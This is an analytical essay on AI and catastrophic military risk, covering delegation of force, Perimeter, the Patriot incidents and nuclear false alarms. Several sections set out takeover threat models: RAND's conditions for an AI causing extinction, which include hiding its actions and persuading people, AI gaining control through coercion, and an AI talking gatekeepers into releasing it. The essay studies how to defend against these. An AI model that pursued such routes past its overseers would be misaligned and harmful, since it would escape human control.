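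Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying the same factors for every kind of catastrophe, because a zero for any factor makes the total zero. An analyst might enter zero for a model with no software tools and conclude that it is perfectly safe, even though people can still act on what it writes. They use different sets of factors for different routes to catastrophe and do not assign numbers to any of them. This avoids false precision, but their framework therefore cannot be used to determine whether capability or access matters more. The three-factor model can be used for this, one kind of accident at a time, if someone supplies the numbers. However, it counts all disasters equally, so their severity has to be measured separately, using reach and reversibility.

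### Fewer errors and closer links

The calculation above suggests an objection to the argument. If better systems make fewer errors, a government that worries only about connections may leave a poor system in a dangerous role when it could have installed a good one. This objection is largely right for automatic defences that have to react within seconds. These weapons cannot work without a tight link, so better software may be the best remaining way to reduce the risk.

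It is less convincing where nobody can measure the errors. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank, describes a "capability-reliability gap". He notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The problem is worse for missile warning. Developers have no real attack to test on, so they might show that a new model is much better at everything they can test and still not know how often it would report an attack that was not happening.

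Fewer errors can also mean less practice at catching them. If a system gives ten false alarms a year, its crew know what one looks like. If its replacement gives one every ten years, most of the crew will never have seen one, and they will have good reason to trust the machine. False alarms are then 100 times rarer, so the risk still falls unless the crew become more than 100 times as likely to miss one.

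A related objection is that capability creates pressure to connect AI to other systems. Organisations have more reason to give a system control when it works well enough to save time and staff. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes particular enthusiasm for agents that can act on their own and might replace people. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation may recognise a danger and deploy a system anyway because it expects its competitors to do so.

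Suppose an army starts with the weak adviser in the table, which has a yearly risk of disaster of 0.001. Its successor produces one dangerous output a year instead of ten. Officers come to trust it, and their commander lets it send targets straight to some of the batteries, which raises the chance that a dangerous output leads to force from 0.01 to 0.2. The officers also check less carefully, so the chance that nobody stops such an output rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The yearly risk is now 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, ten times what it was with the weaker system.

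More generally, suppose that as capability *c* rises, dangerous outputs fall in proportion to 1/*c* and the product of the two chances rises in proportion to *c*ᵏ. The risk is then proportional to *c*ᵏ⁻¹. Better systems reduce the risk if *k* is less than one, despite their closer links, and increase it if *k* is more than one. In the example, *k* is two.

This cannot go on forever, because neither chance can exceed one. Once the army has removed every check, fewer errors mean less risk. But to be as safe as the original adviser, a system with complete control would have to produce no more than one dangerous output in a thousand years, which is one ten-thousandth of the adviser's rate.

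If capability drives connection in this way, presenting them as rival causes is misleading, because much of the danger from connection would be an effect of capability. The advice to governments would still be sound. An army that adopted the better model but kept the old rules for its batteries would have a risk of 0.0001, a hundredth of the risk under the relaxed rules. Armed forces have resisted this kind of convenience before, for example by fitting US nuclear weapons with electronic locks that slow down their use. It is much less clear whether other organisations would accept similar delays, especially where a delay costs money every day and the disaster it guards against may never happen.

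### RAND's extinction study

An engineered pandemic is the usual example of a catastrophe that would need no link to weapons or military command. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined this scenario along with nuclear war and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They assessed whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone and left aside whether it would try.

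They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People are too widely dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and burning the most flammable areas would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because survivors could move towards the poles. However, a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI system could arrange their production without anyone noticing.

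The RAND team found it plausible that a pandemic could cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But a combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100 per cent lethal, and AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

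RAND concluded that in all these scenarios, the AI system would fail unless it met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as an objective; gain control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals; persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing for long enough; and keep operating after society had collapsed.

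Control of physical systems is therefore a requirement, which supports the argument about connection. But the other three requirements, persuading people, hiding from them and surviving without them, would all take great ability. If all four are necessary, the study gives no reason to call one the most important, but blocking any one would be enough. That is a reason to look for the one governments can most easily deny, and control of launch systems is a good candidate. Fewer conditions apply to disasters short of extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

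The argument that connection matters more than capability is weaker for engineered pandemics. A pathogen design still needs a channel to cause harm, but that channel could be a person with a laboratory who asks an AI model for advice, then makes and releases the organism. A government could remove every AI system from its armed forces and power stations without affecting this risk. It could restrict the supply of laboratory materials, but it could not separate AI from everyone who might misuse its advice. What a model can explain, and what it refuses to explain, therefore matters far more here than it does for a false missile alarm. The argument is much easier to defend if it covers only harm through military force and infrastructure.

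In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory disputes RAND's conclusions. It complains that RAND gives no reason why a very advanced AI system would limit itself to the three methods in the study. Its main criticism is that an AI system would not have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, which had about nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once in control, an AI system could take as long as it liked to cause extinction.

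One reader replied that RAND had deliberately considered only methods that could kill everyone and had not tried to reassure anybody about nuclear war. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't address the point about control. The Rotterdam example shows that a small number of deaths can have a very large effect, though it also depends on connection. The Dutch surrendered because German troops were already in the country and German bombers could destroy the next city. A threat from an AI system would need comparable force behind it, and the easiest forces for it to use would be the ones people had already connected to it.

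RAND's finding on nuclear war is also open to dispute. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that counts malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats to human survival, though with a low likelihood. The disagreement hardly matters for decisions about command systems. A nuclear war that left some survivors would still be among the worst things that could happen, and the prospect of survivors would not persuade any government to connect an AI system to its missiles. The Observatory points out that the full RAND report treats two routes to nuclear weapons as serious risks. An AI system might deceive the people authorised to use the weapons or gain unauthorised control of them.

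### Whether a capable system can make its own connections

Both of those routes make it hard to separate connection from capability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists gaining access to real-world systems, along with planning and resisting shutdown, among the things AI would have to do much better before it could end the world. On this view, access depends partly on a system's skill at breaking into a network or persuading someone to open it. AI agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

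Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for separating capability from power. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the two as distinct parts of intelligence and argue that capability need not bring power, because people owe their power more to tools than to intelligence, and other people can withhold tools. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, through methods such as auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving a system no more access than it needs. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Kapoor said that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to gain power in the real world. That could be true even if AI advances much faster than he and Narayanan expect.

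Others think that a sufficiently capable AI would defeat any restriction on its access. *Option control*, an essay on how to prevent AI from taking over, describes the strongest version of this position, which is that only a superintelligent agent, meaning one far more capable than any human, could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is right, the connections people allow such an AI make little difference compared with its capability.

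The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of how people and AI will share work to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually conceive it. Their essay therefore offers little answer to someone who finds the idea coherent. The disagreement is about whether some defences would hold however intelligent the opponent is.

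Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* suggests that some safeguards might be reliable even against a superintelligence, because it would still be subject to the limits of physics and mathematics. The paper imagines two people exchanging a secret message while an AI system tries to read it. As the system gets more capable, they add defences, and finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Without the key, the coded text fits every possible message of the same length equally well, so no amount of intelligence could work out which one was sent. The system would have to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over.

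Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that people are the weak point, but argue that persuasion is uncertain and might expose the system, especially if several people have to agree. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one officer. If the officers decide independently, it has a 2.7 per cent chance of persuading all three officers in a group of three, and about a 0.2 per cent chance of persuading all five in a group of five. But if one argument or one forged report would convince them all, the chance stays close to 30 per cent however many there are.

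*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to this proposal, considers requiring several people's agreement a stronger idea than the technical safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer program designed by humans alone, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges even though the equipment was not connected to the internet. The reply also describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI system confined to a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. He often succeeded, but the gatekeepers sometimes refused, even though each was deciding alone. Under a rule requiring several people's agreement, he would have had to persuade all of them.

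The reply also warns that an attacker could choose between weapons, water supplies, nuclear power plants and cars, which are too many targets to protect with teams of careful people. It recommends giving fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons and the controls of vital infrastructure, and increasing the number of people an intruder would have to convince. Nuclear forces already come closest to this, with their sealed codes and two-person rules. Adding a few links for convenience would also undo more protection there than anywhere else.

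The factors in the risk model are harder to separate when a system is skilled at intrusion or persuasion. Its capability raises the chance that nobody stops it, and it may produce dangerous outputs on purpose, which greater reliability would not prevent. Nobody has established how capable a system would have to be before restrictions on access stopped working. The threshold probably depends on the barrier, and would be lower for a password that one employee knows than for an order that several people must approve using separate evidence.

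## Giving a machine the authority to use force

Delegation means giving a machine the authority to use force without a further human decision. An AI system that has been given control of a weapon by its owners does not need to get past any safeguards to use it. A person always decides something beforehand, even if only to switch the machine on, but delegations differ in how much that last decision leaves to the machine and for how long.

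| System | Last human decision | What the machine settles afterwards | Time until force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | To fire at a chosen target | How to steer towards it | Seconds or minutes |
| Air defence in automatic mode | To switch the mode on | Whether to fire, when and at what | Minutes to days |
| Drone that selects its own targets | To send it to an area with a description of what to attack | Which objects fit the description | Minutes or hours |
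| Automatic nuclear retaliation | To switch the system on | Whether an attack has happened and whether to answer it | Unknown, perhaps never |

The systems in the first two rows of the table are old. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces weapons that need no guidance after launch back to the sound-homing torpedoes of the Second World War. Dozens of countries have ships with automatic guns that shoot at incoming missiles. Further down the table, the last person to decide knows less about the facts that would justify using force, even if the machines are no more capable. Someone who fires a homing missile has usually identified the target, while a leader who switches on a nuclear retaliation system has not yet seen any attack.

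### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed, height and path. In one mode the crew approve each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, and a friendly pilot attacked a Patriot.

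Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The device that should have identified it as friendly was not working. A Patriot battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the equipment for contacting headquarters directly had not arrived. They fired and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered radar-homing missiles worldwide, and that narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons would have been safer.

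Within days, the warning equipment in an American F-16 indicated that a hostile radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone made its launchers ready. Paul Scharre reconstructs the next incident in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April, a battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. Its missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

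Only the last of these was strictly delegation. The people who shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves, but almost everything they knew came from the computer that had made the mistake. The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but one order, given for an understandable reason, removed it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, and that the batteries had faced nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. That is only about one per 20,000 flights, but because real missiles were so rare, friendly aircraft still made up roughly two of the eleven objects the batteries engaged. Nuclear warning has the same problem in an extreme form, because a false alarm is possible every day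 and no real attack has ever happened.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often called Dead Hand. The fullest early description is *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) by Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer. Blair drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on American officials who confirmed key details.

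Blair explains the system through a test on 13 November 1984. The general staff, in a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which enabled the station to order a launch by itself. In a war, the station's instruments would check whether it had lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons were exploding nearby. If both were true, equipment would form a launch order and transmit it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting orders that fired the nuclear missiles without their crews. In the test, one such rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. Blair writes that only a small team had to be present, for "certain mechanical procedures".

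Later accounts give that team a much larger role. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) says three officers deep in a bunker were to launch the command rockets. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Isegoria, 2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who describes a series of checks that began only after a high official had switched the system on. The system looked first for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, then for a working line to the general staff. According to a longer extract in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, the system shut down if the line worked and nothing more happened for 15 minutes to an hour. If the line was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

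In this second version, Perimeter delegated the launch to junior officers, and the machine decided only when they received the authority. The people best placed to know contradicted each other on whether the launch was automatic. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with former Soviet officials, conducted for the Pentagon. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told Hines in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button. He added that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger, but that the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

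Another general, Andrian Danilevich, also said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. However, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several interviewees believed the trigger had entered service. Surikov's version is somewhat more convincing, since an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and it fits the later accounts of a crew in a bunker. We can be reasonably confident that the command rockets existed and that someone senior had to activate the system first. The Soviet Union probably never removed the last human decision, but this is still uncertain.

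The officers in the bunker were not a very independent check on the system, because they would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, with only the system's own sensors as evidence of what had happened. Perimeter may still exist. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites a former commander of Russia's missile forces who described it as improved and working.

### The case for automatic retaliation

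One argument for delegating a nuclear launch is that it preserves retaliation if the leaders are dead or cut off, which removes an enemy's reason to try killing them. Delegation can also make a crisis calmer, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less need to fire on an uncertain warning. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) suggests that the Perimeter system gave Soviet leaders this confidence.

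The two writers, who both work on American nuclear deterrence, want the United States to build its own system. They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons are shrinking the time for a decision, perhaps to six minutes or less. In their 2019 article, they consider three other remedies: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence indicates an imminent attack, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They then propose that the president choose responses in advance and that AI detect an attack, select the matching response and direct it.

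The 2024 version has two modes. Soon after taking office, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and pick a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind him of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary he had done so. Several differently designed algorithms would have to produce the same assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

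In automatic mode, the American system could act on the detection of incoming weapons, before anything had exploded and while the president was alive, so a convincing false alarm would be enough to trigger it. In this respect it is more dangerous than Perimeter, which by most accounts needed both nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of communication with the leadership. Requiring several algorithms to agree helps against a flaw in one of them, but not against bad data that all of them receive. Lowther and McGiffin favour keeping separate infrared and radar sensors, but waiting for the radar would use up much of the time they want to save. Their own first alternative, forces that can survive an attack, would address the same fear without this risk, although it would be expensive and would mean accepting a first strike.

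The other argument is that automation makes nuclear threats more credible. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine would not hesitate for that reason. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, Western intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has turned on an AI system that will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO response.

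| Sample | Design | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each read one version | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Each read one version, without the statement that a computer or Putin would make the final decision | Higher with automation | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
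| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | Each read both versions, in random order | About 39% for both | About 9 points lower with automation |

The politicians are the most relevant group, and their answers are the most puzzling. They were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for a machine, or thought that backing down from one would be easier to explain to voters. Reading both versions side by side may also have led some to answer differently.

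The experiment's most important condition, that everyone knows the system is on, would be hard for a real government to reproduce. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same two researchers, acknowledges that a state could bluff and would be very unlikely to share its code as proof. The threat also loses much of its force if the leader can switch the machine off at the last moment, because an adversary may expect him to do so. But without that ability, nobody could stop a mistaken launch. Members of the public seemed to understand this risk. In the first experiment, automation raised their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

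### Whether any government would do it

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments will not give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, now or in the future, but some of its reasons are stronger than others.

There are strong technical reasons not to give an AI system the authority to use nuclear weapons. An enemy could manipulate the data it receives, and there are no records of nuclear wars to train it on. A state might still delegate that authority, because a retaliation system can run on a few fixed rules. The sensors and switches that Korobushin described needed no training data.

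The article then notes that Congress called for a human in the loop in its defence act for 2025, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concedes that governments can change or ignore laws, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no comparable pledge.

Its central claim is that leaders are too sure of their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. This is persuasive when a leader is alive and in contact with his forces. But Perimeter was built for when leaders were dead or cut off from their forces, and a leader who refuses to share a power during his life can still arrange for its use after his death. American presidents made such arrangements too. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior US commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation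 if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

The article also predicts a public outcry, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". An outcry would deter a president from announcing such a system but would do less to stop a secret one, and the Soviet public had no say over Perimeter.

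Authoritarian leaders, according to the article, are even less willing to share power. The Soviet record suggests that this reluctance can also lead them to automate. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders found it unthinkable to give officers advance authority to launch, and automated retaliation instead. A ruler who fears his generals more than a malfunction may prefer the machine. Still, if Surikov and Danilevich were right, the Soviet high command considered full automation when it most feared an American attack, and rejected the idea. That supports the article's conclusion better than most of the reasons it gives.

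Finally, the article says that armed forces have no need for AI here, because nuclear targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 published AI requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about priorities, although secret projects would not appear in it. But Lowther and McGiffin want automation to save time rather than to find targets, and the article itself warns that hypersonic weapons could cut decision time to under ten minutes.

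So there is good evidence that most governments probably won't give a machine this authority, but saying that none will goes too far. Schwartz and Horowitz also think most leaders are unlikely to do it. They think a state would be more tempted if it feared losing its leadership in a first strike or was losing a conventional war. Governments are therefore most likely to delegate this authority when false alarms are most dangerous.

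### Conventional weapons and the path upward

Armed forces are much more willing to delegate conventional force. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can keep following a target in the last part of an attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to buy millions of drones, which would be difficult to manage without autonomy. AI Frontiers reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks with the help of AI that tracked and sorted them, and that American drones circled in search of hidden launchers. AI was used extensively in targeting, but the figures don't measure how often a weapon fired without a further human decision, which governments seldom disclose.

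The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. The command will probably help the services buy and use more drones, though it does not by itself give drones more authority. International rules are further off, since governments agreed only in November 2026 to start drafting them.

Navies have used automatic guns for decades, but formal delegation has so far not spread to the highest levels of command, and no president has concluded that a computer should decide on nuclear war. Navies automate a ship's guns because the threat arrives in seconds, the targets are easy to describe and the shells do limited damage. Few of these reasons apply to a head of state's decision about nuclear war.

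Letting machines use force at lower levels of command can affect strategic decisions even if nobody transfers authority over those decisions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists bypassing human firebreaks, the points at which people can halt escalation, among the risks that researchers associate with AI in the nuclear domain. If an automatic battery shot down a nuclear-armed rival's patrol aircraft, as the Patriots shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, the president would keep all his powers but would have to manage a crisis that nobody chose to start.

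Autonomous weapons could also give the other side a reason to automate nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that faster conventional war may make a state fear rapid defeat and the loss of its leaders, and so want to be able to retaliate without them. Drones that hunt mobile launchers would add to that fear if some of the launchers carried nuclear missiles. The state might then expect to lose much of its nuclear deterrent within days, even if its enemy was looking only for conventional weapons.

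## AI that informs the people who decide

An AI system with no authority to use force can still cause its use by misinforming someone who has that authority. Armed forces use the term "decision support" for software that sorts information, assesses situations or proposes options, and leaves the decision to a person. As with the head of state's private chatbot, the fewer other sources of information that person has, the more tightly the system is coupled to the use of force.

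Early-warning software determines which sensor signals appear on an officer's screen as possible missiles. Fusion software combines several sensors and intelligence reports into one picture, which is easier to read but can hide disagreements between sources. Targeting software produces a ranked list of people and buildings, and an officer who checks it can remove a wrong entry but will probably not notice a missing one. Planning software offers a commander a few courses of action. If it offers three ways to attack but not the option of waiting an hour for better information, a tired commander may not think of waiting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, calls for more research on how people react to the framing and pattern of such options.

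### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

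NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the popular version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Engineers could not reproduce the failure. The remedy was to build a test facility away from the warning centre, as Congress's auditors describe in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

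Checking the sensors stopped this alarm. Six minutes after it began, the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and the radar sites told NORAD that they had detected none. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that relations with Moscow were also fairly calm, so some officers doubted the warning from the start.

The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators for the Armed Services Committee, traces it to a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that composed NORAD's messages. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos.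 NORAD's own staff had no display of what they were sending.

At Strategic Air Command, the screen showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The fault appeared again three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

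During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that the number was 2,200. He believed the United States had to strike back, and he was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980.

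Official investigators disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Senators Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country was not close to starting a nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the data at every step. GAO concluded that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Sagan, whose study of nuclear safety covered the same events, thought officers might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

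In both years, the fault lay in computers that handled data from many sensors at once, and people caught it by checking the sensors directly. Strategic Air Command changed its rules in response. Its duty officer had been told to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's message with the data he received directly from the sensors. This cost almost nothing and loosened the coupling considerably. However, only the satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles had a direct line to his command post. Data from all other sensors still reached him through NORAD, so he could not check it this way.

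### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers in a bunker outside Moscow reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty, with orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. "The siren howled, but I just sat there for a few seconds," he later told the BBC, as quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov The Man Who Saved the World Dies at 77* (2017). The month was already tense after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

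Petrov decided that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and nothing unusual appeared on the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The man who saved the world* explains that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles.

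In this case the sensor itself was wrong, so rechecking its data would not have helped. Petrov doubted the warning because of things he knew from outside the system, and an officer who knew only what the computer reported would have had little reason to doubt it. But Petrov's main reason was a guess about American strategy, and a real attack with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same on his screen.

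### Two sensors and one model

The United States was already checking satellite warnings against radar before the formal guidance that followed these alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that this check had been a critical feature of the system for many years. The satellites compare a heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, and operators cannot make the system much less sensitive without risking missing a real launch. In 1979, NORAD's officers held 1,544 routine conferences, more than four a day, about events that turned out not to be threatening or ambiguous launches. They held another 78 about possible threats to North America.

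Radars make mistakes too, but for different reasons. In 1960, a radar in Greenland detected echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. In October 1979, another radar identified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a missile. Sunlight on a cloud does not produce a radar echo, and the moon does not look like a rocket motor in infrared, so if radar and infrared sensors both report a missile in the same place, there most likely is one.

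That reasoning works only if the sensors fail independently. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and the alarms are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days (0.001 × 0.001). But if 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, those alone will produce 50 joint false alarms in a million days (0.05 × 0.001). The remaining false alarms will coincide on about one more day, for a total of about 51.

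Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in a million each day and that each sensor would detect 99 per cent of attacks. About 98 per cent of attacks would then be detected by both sensors, an average of 0.98 in a million days. The chance that a joint alarm is real is the number of these attacks divided by the number of all joint alarms, real and false. For independent sensors this is 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 1), or about 49 per cent, and for sensors that share faults it is 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 51), or about 2 per cent.

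| | Independent faults | 5 per cent of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| Joint false alarms per million days | 1 | 51 |
| Average time between them | 2,700 years | 54 years |
| Chance that a joint alarm is real | about 50% | about 2% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much a small overlap matters. Officers who believed their sensors were independent would think a joint alarm had about a 50% chance of being real, when it would be false about 98% of the time.

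A single AI model that processes both satellite and radar data can create such an overlap even if the sensors have nothing in common. A flaw in its training or a bad software update would affect its reading of both. The model might also use one sensor to interpret the other. For example, if the satellite has just reported a launch, the model may classify a faint radar echo nearby as a missile when it would normally dismiss the echo as noise. An officer then sees two sensors in agreement, although the radar result is largely based on the satellite report. Interpreting the radar this way would probably make the model more accurate in ordinary tests, because the satellite is usually right.

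A model can make each sensor much more accurate and still make the system more dangerous. Suppose a new model cuts each sensor's false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one day in 10,000, but half of the remaining false alarms come from the model and affect both sensors. There would be about 50 joint false alarms in a million days, compared with about one for the old pair, whose sensors failed independently. To do as well as the old pair, the model's shared faults would have to occur no more than about once in 2,700 years. Engineers could simulate that many days of operation, but only with the kinds of fault they had thought of.

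*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends several algorithms trained on different data, independent sources that people can use to check the result, and a warning system that still works without AI. Different training data would not have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip corrupted messages after all the analysis was complete. The independent sources are therefore the most valuable of the three, provided they reach the officer by a separate route.

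### What better analysis could prevent

The case for AI in early warning is that many false alarms come from poor analysis, which AI can improve. Agahi describes software that filters out false tracks, systems that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and systems that could spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. Higgins adds that faster analysis could give a president more time to think.

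Past false alarms suggest where AI would help. The strongest example is the 1983 alarm, when sunlight on clouds fooled a Soviet satellite. Engineers can collect as many recordings of this effect as they need, and a classifier trained on them might well have rejected the false signals. The faults of June 1980 required only simpler measures. NORAD added programs that check whether an outgoing message matches its source data, and changed the format of its line checks so that they no longer resembled a warning.

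AI might have made the alarm of November 1979 worse. Engineers would have to train a warning model largely on simulated attacks because they lack real ones. A simulated attack that leaked into the live system would look exactly like the attacks the model was trained to detect.

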